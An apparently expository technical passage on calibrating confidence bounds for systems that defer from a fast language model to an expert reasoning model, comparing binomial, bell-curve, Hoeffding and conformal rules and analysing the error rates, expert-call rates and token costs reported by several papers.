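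$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03/0.5-0.03^2}{600}}\approx 0.0099,$$

and the calibration-sample error has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03\times0.97}{300}}\approx 0.0098.$$

The two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and the total standard deviation is 0.014. The margin in the bound covers only the audit error, so it is too small by a factor of about 1.4.

Raising m makes this worse, because the margin shrinks while the calibration-sample error stays the same. The table shows the chance that a threshold passes when its risk is just above the tolerance of 0.03. These chances are calculated from the binomial distribution for the binary loss, with 300 problems and a fair coin. The middle column treats the 300 problems as the whole population, as PAC labels would. The last column treats them as a random sample, which a promise about future questions requires.

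| Draws (m) | False pass, pool risk just above 0.03 | False pass, population risk just above 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 11% | 21% |
| 6,000 | 6% | 34% |
| 60,000 | 5% | 46% |

With a fixed pool, more draws bring the failure rate down to the promised 5 percent. The excess at 600 draws comes from the bell-curve approximation, which is rough when the audit finds only a handful of losses. For future questions, more draws raise the failure rate from 21 to 46 percent, because after 60,000 draws the bound almost equals the pool risk, and the pool risk of a random set of 300 problems is below the population risk nearly half the time.

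These figures are for the worst case, in which the grid contains a candidate whose risk is just above the tolerance. If the lowest unsafe candidate has a risk well above 0.03, it is less likely to pass.

Theorem 3.2 still holds after the correction because it assumes bounds that are valid for the population. The correction does invalidate the earlier claim that the bell-curve bound meets this assumption once m is large enough. The current text states that a bound for the calibration pool isn't sufficient by itself, but the algorithm still uses the bell-curve bound and the experiments still set m to n/π. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover them.

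The simplest way to close the gap is to ask the expert about each of the 300 problems once. The 300 losses are then independent draws from the population, so the developer can use an exact binomial bound, which Bates and colleagues recommend for any loss that is either 0 or 1. With a tolerance of 0.03, a threshold passes only if at most three of the 300 problems produce a loss. A threshold whose expected loss is just above 0.03 passes about 2 percent of the time. This method takes 300 expert answers, while the original audit needs about 190 because some problems are never drawn and others get only tails.

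To save expert calls, the developer can do as HyPAC does and toss one coin for each problem instead of drawing repeatedly. The records are again independent draws from the population. But a fair coin yields only about 150 expert answers, and with an exact bound, a threshold passes only if there is no loss in the audit.

A service with many logged questions can do better by keeping the 600 draws but taking them from a pool of 30,000 questions, which requires about 300 expert answers. The calibration-sample error then falls to a standard deviation of 0.001, small enough to ignore next to the audit error. The logged questions must still come from the same distribution as the future ones. The method also still relies on the bell-curve approximation, so the developer would need an exact bound, or more draws, to get close to 5 percent.

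### What a test set adds

Researchers can't observe the population risk on real benchmarks, so they measure the average loss on a separate test set. This average has its own sampling error. Theorem 3.3 in *PAC Reasoning* accounts for it. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a test set of N questions, the measured loss R̂(û) satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\hat R(\hat u)\le\varepsilon+t\big)\ge 1-\alpha-e^{-2Nt^2}$$

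for any t > 0. The system can miss the limit ε + t in two ways. Either calibration chose an unsafe threshold, which has probability at most α, or the threshold was safe and the test questions were unusually unfavourable. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of such a test set to the exponential term.

The result is weak for the test sets in these experiments. With the 200 test problems of MATH-500, reducing the exponential term to 0.05 requires t to be about 0.087. The theorem then guarantees, with 90 percent probability, only that the measured loss is at most about 0.117. The fast model's loss on these problems is just 0.0435 even without the expert, so the guarantee is almost uninformative. Reducing t to 0.01 would take about 15,000 test problems.

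### Several fast models

The method extends to systems with more than one fast model. With two, the developer chooses thresholds u₁ ≤ u₂ on a single score, as in HyPAC.

The population risk need not rise with each threshold in such a system, although an earlier text asserted that it does. Let d₁ and d₂ be the losses of the two fast models on a question. Raising the lower threshold from a to b moves the questions with scores between a and b from the second model to the first, and the risk changes by

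$$R(b,u_2)-R(a,u_2)=\mathbb{E}\big[(d_1-d_2)\,\mathbf{1}\{a\le U(x)<b\}\big].$$

This can be negative even if the second model is better on average. For example, suppose a tenth of all questions have scores between 0.1 and 0.2, and the average loss on these is 2 percent for the first model and 5 percent for the second. Raising u₁ from 0.1 to 0.2 then lowers the total risk by 0.003.

The current text avoids the problem with the same change that would fix HyPAC's proof. The developer lists the threshold pairs before calibration, and the search tests them in that order, stops at the first failure and returns the last pair that passed. The proof of Theorem 3.2 holds whether the risks later in the list rise or fall.

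The order does affect how often the expert is called. Suppose three pairs in the list have risks of 0.010, 0.034 and 0.022, and the tolerance is 0.03. The third pair is safe, but the search can reach it only if the second pair falsely passes, which happens with a probability of at most 5 percent. The search will usually return the first pair or the fallback, and so call the expert more often than necessary.

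Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow a search to start from several places if the starts split the permitted chance of error. A developer with two promising lists could test each at 97.5 percent confidence and keep the overall level at 95 percent. With probability at least 1−α, the threshold pairs that pass before the first failure are all safe, so the developer can choose the cheapest pair instead of the last. The cheapest is often not the last, because a later pair may send fewer questions to the expert but more to the costlier of the two fast models.

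## How much calibration data is needed, and how often the promise is kept

Theorem 3.2 holds with any upper bound that is valid for the population risk at each threshold, so the developer has to choose one. The common bounds differ greatly when losses are rare and calibration questions are few, as is usual for a system that defers to an expert.

### The same 300 questions under five rules

Suppose the developer has both models' answers to all 300 calibration questions, so there is no audit or weighting. The loss is 0 or 1, the tolerance is 0.03, the confidence level is 95 percent, and the developer tests a single threshold fixed beforehand. Whether the threshold passes depends only on how many of the kept answers are losses. For each rule, the table gives the largest number of losses permitted and, in the last column, the chance that a threshold passes when its true risk is just above 3 percent.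 A rule keeps the 95 percent promise only if that chance is at most 5 percent. The chances come from the binomial distribution, which the number of losses follows under i.i.d. sampling.

| Rule | Losses permitted | Chance of a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 9 | 59% |
| Conformal risk control | 8 | 45% |
| Bell-curve bound | 5 | 11% |
| Exact binomial bound | 3 | 2% |
| Hoeffding's bound | fails even with 0 | 0% |

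The plain average leaves no margin for chance variation. A threshold right at the limit produces nine losses on average, so it passes more than half the time.

The exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the highest risk that is still compatible with the number of losses observed. For k losses among n questions, it is the r that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,r^{j}(1-r)^{n-j}=\alpha.$$

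If the true risk were above r, the probability of k or fewer losses would be below α. *COIN* (2025), a method for selective question answering, includes a proof that the bound is valid. The bound falls below the true risk only when the loss count is unusually low, which happens with probability at most α. Three losses in 300 give a bound of 0.0256, and four give 0.0302, which is just too high.

The false-pass rate here is 2 percent rather than 5 because losses come in whole numbers, and permitting a fourth loss would raise the rate to 5.2 percent. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) says this bound's coverage is exactly the stated level, but for counts the stated level is only a minimum.

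The bell-curve bound permits five losses, since 0.0167 plus a margin of 0.0122 is below 0.03. Its false-pass rate is about twice the permitted 5 percent, because the binomial distribution is lopsided when few losses are expected and the estimated spread is smallest in samples that happen to contain few losses. If a sample contains no losses, the estimated spread and the bound are both zero, even after only ten questions. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against bell-curve intervals for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. It finds that bootstrap intervals, which resample the data, also perform poorly, and recommends better-suited frequentist methods or Bayesian intervals. The example has 300 questions, but the quality of the approximation depends on the expected number of losses, which is only nine.

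With all 300 losses observed, the margin of Hoeffding's bound is smaller than the 0.11 of the audit:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{600}}\approx 0.071.$$

This is still more than twice the tolerance. A threshold with no losses would need 1,665 calibration questions to pass, compared with 99 under the exact binomial bound. The margin is this wide because it has to cover the largest possible spread, which occurs when half the questions are losses. Unlike the binomial formula, this looser bound also works for losses between 0 and 1, such as the semantic loss.

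Bounds that use the observed spread of the losses may not help at this sample size. The empirical Bernstein bound in Basu's comparison includes a term of 3 ln(3/α)/n, which is 0.041 here even before the losses are counted. Betting-based bounds also adapt to the data and are often tighter.

Basu tested nine combinations of bounds and search rules on requests to personal assistants. A small classifier recognises the request and serves a stored response, or defers to a language model when its confidence is low. On a dataset with only 134 calibration items, Hoeffding-type bounds were unusable for error targets below 20 percent. The search rule also made a large difference. On a larger dataset with a target of 10 percent, Hoeffding's bound let the classifier handle 73.8 percent of requests when the permitted failure probability was divided among all candidate thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing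 raised this to 94.0 percent.

### Conformal risk control promises an average

Conformal risk control permits eight losses in the example and is valid too, but its promise is weaker. The rule treats the next question as if it were certain to be a loss, and accepts a threshold if the average including that extra loss is within the tolerance:

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\varepsilon.$$

Eight losses give 9/301, or 0.0299. Nine give 10/301, or 0.0332.

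The guarantee would hold if the developer could calibrate on all 301 questions, including the new one, and chose the highest threshold with an average loss of at most ε. Each question is equally likely to be the new one, so the new question's expected loss would also be at most ε. In practice, the developer doesn't know the new question's loss and assumes the worst, which can only make the threshold stricter, so the guarantee still holds. The argument only requires the questions to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, which is slightly weaker than i.i.d.

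Conformal risk control bounds 𝔼[R(û)], the expected risk over calibration sets. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) contrasts this with the high-probability guarantee of risk-controlling prediction sets. If half of all calibration sets led to a risk of 1 percent and the other half to 5 percent, conformal risk control would meet a tolerance of 3 percent, even though half the developers would have a system that exceeds it.

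*Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to models that can abstain. A model writes 16 separate chains of reasoning for each question, and the system takes a vote over their answers, giving more weight to chains that score higher on quality. It gives the winning answer if that answer's share of the vote exceeds a threshold, and otherwise abstains. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention, so abstaining has the same role as calling the expert. Each experiment used 20 random splits, each with 200 questions for calibration and 1,100 for testing.

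With a target of 10 percent, the rule permits 19 losses among the 200 calibration examples. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, one reward model's weights gave a mean error of 9.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points across splits. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, about four splits in ten exceeded the target. Some of that variation comes from the test questions, but most is probably due to the small calibration sets. The result is consistent with the theorem, which bounds only the mean error, but it would clearly violate a guarantee that the error stays within the target with 95 percent probability.

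Which guarantee is more useful depends on how often the developer calibrates. A service that recalibrates every day with fresh questions will, over time, have an error rate close to the average. A company that calibrates once and uses the threshold for a year relies on a single calibration set, so it has more reason to want the high-probability guarantee.

### A simulation in which the true risk is known

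To check the promise against a known population risk, *PAC Reasoning* includes a simulation. Each artificial question has a score s drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the fast answer is a loss with probability

$$p(s)=\lambda\,(0.01+0.20\,s^2).$$

The losses are "regular" when λ = 1, with a tolerance of 4 percent, and rare when λ = 0.25, with a tolerance of 1 percent. The risk at threshold t is λ(0.01t + 0.0667t³). The highest safe threshold is about 0.784 in both cases, so an ideal system would keep 78 percent of the fast answers.

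The researchers observed the loss on every calibration question, which removed the audit noise and the problem of repeated draws. They used 1,000 evenly spaced candidate thresholds and the first-failure search, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. The lowest unsafe candidate, 0.785, has a risk only slightly above the tolerance, so this is close to the hardest case for any bound. The table shows how often the chosen threshold was unsafe. Its third column gives the expected number of losses at a threshold whose risk equals the tolerance.

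| Calibration questions | Losses | Expected losses | Bell curve | Exact binomial | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | regular | 20 | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0% |
| 500 | rare | 5 | 11.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| 2,000 | regular | 80 | 5.0% | 3.8% | 0% |
| 2,000 | rare | 20 | 5.8% | 3.4% | 0% |

The bell-curve bound fails most often when only five losses are expected, and its failure rate falls to the promised 5 percent when 80 are expected. The two settings with 20 expected losses have similar failure rates, although one has four times as many questions. With 1,000 repetitions, the 95 percent interval for the highest failure rate runs from 9.8 to 13.9 percent, so chance can't explain the excess over 5 percent.

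A direct calculation gives almost the same figures for rare losses. With 500 questions and a tolerance of 1 percent, the bell-curve bound permits two losses and the exact bound permits one. A threshold whose true loss rate is exactly 1 percent produces two or fewer losses 12.3 percent of the time, and one or none 4.0 percent of the time.

Hoeffding's bound was never wrong, but with 500 calibration questions the system using it sent everything to the expert in both settings, because the bound's margin of 5.5 percentage points is larger than either tolerance. With 2,000 questions the margin falls to 2.7 points, which is small enough for the system to keep some fast answers at a tolerance of 4 percent but too large at 1 percent.

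### Coarse scores

The same simulation shows what happens when many questions share a score, so that the system has to keep or defer them all together.

*PAC Reasoning* first squeezed the scores into narrower and narrower ranges and moved the candidate thresholds with them. The system kept the same questions in all 12,000 comparisons, because only the order of the scores matters. With 500 calibration questions, regular losses and the bell-curve bound, coarser rounding of the scores reduced the average share of fast answers kept from 67.2 percent with 100 levels to 65.2 percent with 20 and 57.6 percent with five. With five levels, each group holds a fifth of all questions. If the next group would take the risk over the tolerance, the search must stop before it, even if most of the permitted error is unused.

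Squeezing scores into a narrow range and rounding them does more harm than either alone. With scores stored to three decimal places, a range 0.1 wide still has 100 levels. When the researchers narrowed the range to 0.01, the share of answers kept fell to 62.5 percent, and at 0.001 the system sent everything to the expert. This problem could easily arise with the token-probability score, because one very doubtful digit in a long answer may change the average by only 0.002. Developers should store such scores at full precision and place the candidate thresholds where the scores lie.

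Coarse scores can also make the system erratic. Stated confidence tends to cluster on a few values. When it was used on ZebraLogic, the share of puzzles sent to the expert had a standard deviation of 20.7 points across runs, compared with 7.5 points for token probabilities. Gu and colleagues also tested simple majority voting, where the winning share can only be a multiple of 1/16. Any threshold below 1 keeps every question on which all 16 chains agree. With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, the system answered an average of 37 percent of questions at a target error rate of 10 percent, with a standard deviation of 28 points between splits. At a target of 5 percent it answered none, because the unanimous answers alone contained too many errors.

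### Success counts on real benchmarks

*PAC Reasoning* reports how many of 100 runs had a test loss within the tolerance on MATH-500 and ZebraLogic. With Qwen3 models and token probabilities, 89 runs succeeded on MATH-500 at a tolerance of 3 percent, and 85 on ZebraLogic at 8 percent. The exact 95 percent confidence intervals for these success rates are 81 to 94 percent and 76 to 91 percent, both below the promised 95 percent. With a pair of Llama-based models and a tolerance of 10 percent, 92 and 91 runs succeeded on the two benchmarks using token probabilities, and 87 and 88 using stated confidence.

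These counts don't directly test the promise, because the measured test loss has its own sampling error. On MATH-500, a run counts as a success if at most six of the 200 test problems are losses. A system with a true risk of exactly 2 percent, well within the tolerance, would pass on only 89 percent of independent test sets. The match with the reported count is a coincidence, but a system whose true risk is always within the tolerance could produce such a count.

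Theorem 3.3 allows for this noise with a slack of 0.087, most of which comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Under the binomial distribution, a threshold with a risk of at most 3 percent has a 96 percent chance of producing ten or fewer losses among 200 problems, which is a test loss of at most 5 percent. A fair criterion for these runs would therefore be a test loss of at most 5 percent in at least 90 percent of independent repetitions, but the paper doesn't report how many repetitions met that limit.

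The test sets in these experiments aren't independent either, because every run splits the same 500 problems. Suppose the fast model loses on 15 of the 500 at some threshold, or 3 percent. If only five of those problems land in the calibration set, the threshold looks safer than it is, and the other ten must be in the test set, giving a test loss of 5 percent. An independent test set would contain six such problems on average. A calibration set with too few losses is always paired with a test set with too many, which makes the success count lower than it would be with fresh test questions. But 100 splits of one benchmark can't show how the results would vary with a different set of problems. The paper notes that its intervals describe this splitting procedure and not the population risk.

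Noise in the test set explains less of the shortfall on ZebraLogic. The mean loss was 6.2 percent, and a system with exactly that risk would pass about 96 percent of independent 500-puzzle tests. The threshold must have varied considerably between runs, and some of the 15 failures probably had thresholds that were too high. That would be unsurprising, because these experiments use the bell-curve bound with a margin that covers only the audit error.

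Comparisons with the baselines need more caution. The paper reports that the plain-average rule succeeded in 36 runs on MATH-500 and none on ZebraLogic, where its mean loss was 9.6 percent. But by the argument behind conformal risk control, the rule's expected test loss on ZebraLogic can't exceed 41/501, or 8.2 percent, with 500 calibration puzzles and random splits. A separate experiment in the same paper, with a tolerance of 8.2 percent, found a mean loss of 8.4 percent, as the theory predicts. The ZebraLogic result therefore probably reflects a mistake or an unreported difference in the set-up. Other entries are inconsistent. For the Llama pair on MATH-500, a prompting method that shortens the reasoning has a mean loss of 13.5 percent and yet 100 successes at a tolerance of 10 percent, while a learned router has a mean loss of zero and only 56 successes. These errors are in the baseline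 rows, but they are a reason to trust the simulation more than any of the benchmark counts.

### How many calibration questions are enough

*PAC Reasoning* varied the share of each benchmark used for calibration from 10 to 90 percent. On MATH-500, with token probabilities and the semantic loss, the mean test loss only went from 0.0331 to 0.0344, and the token savings stayed between 14 and 19 percent. But the smallest MATH-500 calibration set, 50 problems, isn't enough in general. With a binary loss and a tolerance of 3 percent, 50 problems are too few to certify any threshold under the exact bound. The semantic loss is easier to estimate because most answers have a small loss, whereas under the binary loss a few answers account for all of it. A stable mean also doesn't show how often individual runs exceed the tolerance.

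Gu and colleagues increased the calibration set from 50 to 500 questions on GSM8K, with a target error of 10 percent. The mean error stayed between 9.4 and 10.2 percent, but the standard deviation of the error fell from 4.0 to 1.1 points. Under conformal risk control, more data makes the error more predictable without moving its mean further below the target, so a large share of calibration sets still produce an error slightly above the target.

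Under a high-probability guarantee, more data mainly lets the system use more of the permitted error. The next table applies the exact binomial bound to a binary loss with a tolerance of 3 percent and 95 percent confidence. The last two columns show how often the search would accept a threshold with a true risk of 1 or 2 percent, both within the tolerance.

| Calibration questions | Losses permitted | Accepts a risk of 1% | Accepts a risk of 2% |
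|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 37% | 13% |
| 300 | 3 | 65% | 15% |
| 500 | 8 | 93% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 20 | over 99% | 56% |
| 3,000 | 74 | over 99% | 97% |

With 300 calibration questions, the size used for MATH-500, the system will usually have to choose a threshold with a risk near 1 percent, which leaves two thirds of the tolerance unused. With 1,000 questions, it can choose one with a risk of 2 percent a little more than half the time. A small calibration set therefore leads to unnecessary expert calls later, so a service that handles many questions can justify a larger one.

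For small tolerances, the number of questions needed is roughly inversely proportional to the tolerance. At 1 percent, the developer needs at least 299 questions for a threshold with no losses to pass, and about 3,000 for the same flexibility as 1,000 questions provide at 3 percent.

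## What the guarantee costs in expert calls and tokens

*PAC Reasoning* reports an *expert-call rate* and *token savings*. The expert-call rate is the share of test questions that go to the expert because their uncertainty score is at or above the threshold. The token savings compare the number of tokens the system generates with the number the reasoning model would have generated alone.

### The link between calls and tokens

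Suppose the fast answer to a question has f tokens and the expert's answer has t. The system always writes the fast answer first, because the uncertainty score depends on it, and adds the expert's answer if the score is too high. The share of tokens saved on this question is

$$1-\frac{f+t\cdot\mathbf{1}\{U(x)\ge\hat u\}}{t}=1-\frac{f}{t}-\mathbf{1}\{U(x)\ge\hat u\}.$$

The reported token savings are the average of this quantity over the test questions. The indicator averages to the expert-call rate, so

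$$\text{token savings}=100\%-\text{expert-call rate}-r,$$

where r is the average of f/t. If fast answers are half as long as the expert's and the expert takes 20 percent of the questions, the system saves 100 − 20 − 50 = 30 percent.

The term r is the fixed overhead of trying the fast model first, whatever the threshold. Savings turn negative once the expert-call rate exceeds 100% − r. A system that sends everything to the expert has savings of −r, since it writes every answer twice.

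*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) derives the same condition for money. Its system keeps the small model's answer when a calibrated set of plausible answers contains exactly one. If the small model costs c₁ per question and the large one c₂, the system is cheaper than always using the large model only if the fraction of the small model's answers it keeps is greater than c₁/c₂. With costs of 1 and 2.7, it has to keep more than 37 percent. If it keeps 80 percent, the average cost per question is 1.54, which is 43 percent less than always using the large model.

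A system can avoid part of this cost by deciding whether to defer before the fast model writes anything. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains a probe on the fast model's internal activations to predict whether it will succeed. On mathematics problems, a system that used the probe to choose between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B matched the larger model's 91.2 percent accuracy at 17 percent lower cost, but it had no error guarantee.

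### The main experiment

The main experiment in *PAC Reasoning* uses the Qwen3-4B pair with the binary loss, 95 percent confidence and 100 random splits. The tolerance is 3 percent on MATH-500 and 8 percent on ZebraLogic. The table gives averages in percent. "Calibrated" means the threshold chosen with the upper confidence bound.

| Method | MATH-500: loss | Expert calls | Tokens saved | ZebraLogic: loss | Expert calls | Tokens saved |
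|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, token probabilities | 2.1 | 21.5 | 37.6 | 6.2 | 22.5 | 23.1 |
| Calibrated, stated confidence | 2.1 | 24.6 | 36.1 | 5.3 | 27.0 | 21.2 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.05, token probabilities | 1.8 | 14.4 | 43.6 | 0.6 | 77.3 | −34.8 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.05, stated confidence | 3.5 | 2.8 | 66.7 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 32.7 |
| Plain average, token probabilities | 3.5 | 6.0 | 61.5 | 9.6 | 5.5 | 46.6 |
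| Learned router | 4.4 | 2.0 | 74.7 | 7.8 | 23.8 | 39.8 |
| Chain of Draft | 35.5 | none | −1.3 | 4.9 | none | 0.0 |
| NoThinking | 44.5 | none | −4.5 | 3.9 | none | −0.5 |

The two benchmarks have almost the same expert-call rate under the calibrated threshold, but ZebraLogic saves far fewer tokens because its ratio r is higher. The ratio is about 41 percent on MATH-500 and 54 percent on ZebraLogic, where even the fast model writes long answers. The identity implies that savings would disappear at an expert-call rate of 59 percent on MATH-500 and 46 percent on ZebraLogic.

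Under this identity, the published figures also imply inconsistent values of r. Every deferral method uses the same two models on the same problems, so r should be the same in each row. Instead, the MATH-500 rows imply values from 30 to 42 percent, and the ZebraLogic rows from 48 to 58 percent. These ranges exclude the router, which reads only the question and so can skip the fast answer when it calls the expert. The token savings are therefore uncertain by about ten points.

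Results vary widely between runs. On MATH-500 with token probabilities, the standard deviation is 17.9 points for the expert-call rate and 23.2 points for the token savings. The fast model loses to the expert on only about 22 of the 500 problems, so a calibration set contains about 13 such losses, and the threshold depends on where a few of them fall in the ranking. ZebraLogic's calibration set has more than four times as many losses, and its standard deviations are smaller, at 7.5 and 9.1 points. A developer who calibrates only once can't count on getting the average savings.

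#### Comparison with simpler rules

On MATH-500 with token probabilities, the fixed threshold of 0.05 gives a lower loss with fewer calls than the calibrated one, partly because it doesn't vary between runs. As the threshold falls, the same reduction in loss takes more and more calls, so runs with a very low threshold add more calls than runs with a high one save. But nobody could have known beforehand that 0.05 would suit this benchmark. On ZebraLogic, the same threshold and score sent 77 percent of the puzzles to the expert and used a third more tokens than the reasoning model alone.

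The learned router is a classifier trained on 2,000 questions from eight other benchmarks. On MATH-500 it sent 2 percent of problems to the expert, but its loss was 4.35 percent, the same as that of the fast model alone. On ZebraLogic it made slightly more expert calls than the calibrated system and had a higher loss.

Chain of Draft tells the model to keep each reasoning step to five words, and NoThinking removes the explicit reasoning. Neither method defers to an expert. They kept the loss low on ZebraLogic, but on MATH-500 they missed more than a third of the problems that the reasoning model gets right. Both methods are meant to shorten the output, but they saved essentially no tokens on either benchmark, and the paper doesn't explain why.

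Using the uncertainty score to choose which questions to defer takes less than half as many expert calls as choosing at random. To bring the loss on MATH-500 down to 2.1 percent, random deferral would have to send 53 percent of questions to the expert, compared with 21.5 percent for the calibrated system. On ZebraLogic, the figures are 47 percent and 22.5 percent.

*Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (Joshi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares deferral based on its score with random deferral, using Qwen3-4B as the fast model and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode as the expert. The test used MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and limited the error against the answer key instead of the expert-relative loss. At a target error of 30 percent, the score sent 48 percent of questions to the expert, compared with 63 percent for random deferral, and used 19 percent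 less computation. At a target of 25 percent, the score sent 78 percent and random deferral sent 91 percent. The expert gets 23.4 percent of the questions wrong, so the 25 percent target leaves little room for keeping fast answers.

#### The Llama pair

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the fast model and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B as the expert, *PAC Reasoning* needs many more expert calls, even at a tolerance of 10 percent. On MATH-500, it sent 68.9 percent of problems to the expert and saved 11.8 percent of tokens when it used token probabilities. With stated confidence, it sent 54.0 percent and saved 36.5 percent. The fast model does worse than the expert on roughly a quarter of the problems, so the system has to send more than half of those to the expert to stay within the 10 percent tolerance.

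On ZebraLogic, the expert-call rates were 49.9 and 76.8 percent, with reported savings of 1.3 and 3.7 percent. The deferral methods tested with this pair imply values of r from 20 to 106 percent on that benchmark, so at least some of these token figures must be wrong. The fixed threshold of 0.05 also transferred badly to the new pair. It sent every MATH-500 problem to the expert when used with token probabilities, but only 4.8 percent when used with stated confidence, with a loss of 25.8 percent.

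### What a stricter tolerance costs

The next table shows results for the Qwen pair at several tolerances, with token probabilities as the score. All figures are percentages. The token savings are calculated from the identity, with r at 41 and 54 percent. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that match the answer key. The last column gives the accuracy of the plain-average rule when its own tolerance is set so that it calls the expert about equally often.

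| Benchmark | Tolerance | Mean loss | Expert calls | Tokens saved | Accuracy | Accuracy, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 5 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 50 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| MATH-500 | 4 | 2.6 | 13.4 | 46 | 94.1 | 94.4 |
| MATH-500 | 2 | 1.4 | 38.5 | 21 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| MATH-500 | 1 | 0.9 | 63.3 | −4 | 95.5 | 95.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 10.5 | 8.3 | 10.3 | 36 | 83.2 | 83.1 |
| ZebraLogic | 9 | 7.1 | 15.0 | 31 | 84.2 | 84.2 |
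| ZebraLogic | 4.3 | 3.2 | 39.5 | 7 | 87.1 | 87.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 0.9 | 0.6 | 66.2 | −20 | 88.7 | 88.7 |

In the first row, the tolerance of 5 percent is above the fast model's total loss of 4.35 percent, so the system could have met it without the expert. It still sends 8.8 percent of the problems to the expert, because 300 calibration problems are often too few to establish that the fast model's loss is within the tolerance.

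Each further reduction in loss takes more expert calls than the last. On MATH-500, tightening the tolerance from 5 to 4 percent takes about nine extra expert calls for each loss avoided, and tightening it from 2 to 1 percent takes about fifty. At the strictest tolerance on each benchmark, the system generates more tokens than the reasoning model alone, so a developer who pays by the token and needs that level of safety would do better without the fast model.

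The plain average and the calibrated rule are almost equally accurate at similar expert-call rates. Both rank the questions by the same score and send those above a cutoff to the expert, so they can differ only in where they put the cutoff. The upper confidence bound makes the calibrated system defer more questions at a given tolerance, but it doesn't improve the ranking. On MATH-500, the plain average calls the expert on about 13.5 percent of questions at a stated tolerance of 2 percent, and the calibrated system does so at 4 percent. A developer who wants higher accuracy from the same number of calls needs a score that ranks the questions better.

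#### The cost of a fully valid bound

The calibrated figures come from the bell-curve bound, which is too narrow to support a guarantee about future questions. We can use the plain-average results to work out how many expert calls and tokens a valid bound would have used. With 300 problems and a tolerance of 3 percent, the exact binomial bound permits three losses. The plain-average rule permits the same number with a tolerance of 1 percent, so it chooses the same threshold.

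*PAC Reasoning* reports that this rule sent 40.9 percent of MATH-500 problems to the expert, with a mean loss of 1.3 percent. A valid guarantee at 3 percent would therefore have required nearly twice as many expert calls as the main experiment, which sent 21.5 percent of problems to the expert. By the identity, the token savings would have fallen from 38 to about 18 percent.

On ZebraLogic the difference is small. With 500 puzzles and a tolerance of 8 percent, the exact bound permits 29 losses, or 5.8 percent. The published plain-average results on either side of this value suggest that the expert-call rate would be roughly 20 percent, about the same as in the main experiment. But the exact bound requires expert answers to all 500 calibration puzzles, while the audit needs about 316.

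Very cautious bounds can send many more questions to the expert than necessary. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026), several language models discuss a question and then either answer or defer. At the strictest setting reported for MMLU-Pro, the system answered 32.8 percent of the questions, and its wrong answers made up 0.7 percent of all questions, about 4 percent of the permitted risk. When the permitted risk was doubled, it answered 65.6 percent, with wrong answers on 3.2 percent of all questions. That error rate was still well within the original limit, so the strictest setting had unnecessarily deferred half of the questions the system could have answered.

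### Time and money

*PAC Reasoning* uses prices of $1.26 per million output tokens for the reasoning model and $0.42 for the fast one. On the 500 ZebraLogic test puzzles, the system wrote 1.71 million tokens with the fast model and 0.98 million with the reasoning model, while the reasoning model alone would have written 3.67 million. Token use fell by 27 percent and cost by 57 percent, from $4.64 to $1.98. Because of this price difference, the system can cost less than the reasoning model alone even when it writes more tokens in total.

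The 27 percent also differs from the reported token savings of 23 percent, because the reported figure averages the savings on individual questions. A question with a short expert answer counts as much as one with a very long answer, although the provider bills for the total number of tokens.

On the 200 MATH-500 test problems, the reported cost fell by 54 percent, from $1.71 to $0.78. The $0.78 doesn't match the reported token counts of 724,400 fast tokens and 125,500 expert tokens, which cost $0.30 and $0.16, or $0.46 in total. The expert token count is probably the wrong figure. At an expert-call rate of 21.5 percent, it implies about 2,900 tokens for each problem sent to the expert, but the average over all problems is 6,800, and the difficult ones should need more. A cost of $0.78 implies about 8,800 tokens for each problem sent to the expert, which is much more plausible.

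The reported total latency fell by 69 percent on MATH-500, from 266,400 to 82,200 seconds, and by 27 percent on ZebraLogic, from 59,800 to 43,800 seconds. By these figures, the reasoning model running alone produced 5 tokens per second on MATH-500 and 61 on ZebraLogic. This large a gap for the same model suggests that the server settings differed, so the 69 percent reduction is a poor guide to other installations.

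Latency savings also tend to be smaller than you would expect from a simple calculation, because the fast model handles the easy questions and the ones left for the reasoning model take longer than average. Zellinger and Thomson (2025) call this *latency drag* in *Fail Fast, or Ask*. They tested it on 500 of the hardest MATH problems, with Llama 3.1 405B in front of three slower reasoning models and a human expert as the last resort. Llama passed half of the problems to the reasoning model and either answered the rest or sent them straight to the human.

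| Reasoning model | Latency saving expected from averages | Latency saving observed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 36% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 28% |
| OpenAI o3 | 32% | 13% |

The expected figures here follow from the mean latencies Zellinger and Thomson report for each model. Cost savings ranged from 36 percent for DeepSeek R1 to 2 percent for Qwen3-235B, which is cheap to run. Average accuracy on answers not deferred to the human fell by about 3 percent.

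### When calibration pays for itself

The expert-call rate and the token savings do not include the cost of calibration. If calibration costs C and each later question costs s less than with the expert alone, the system becomes cheaper overall after C/s questions. The figures below apply this to MATH-500 at the reported prices.

1. The expert alone costs $1.71 for 200 problems, or $0.00855 each.
2. The deployed system costs $0.78 for 200 problems, or $0.00390 each, so it saves $0.00465 per problem.
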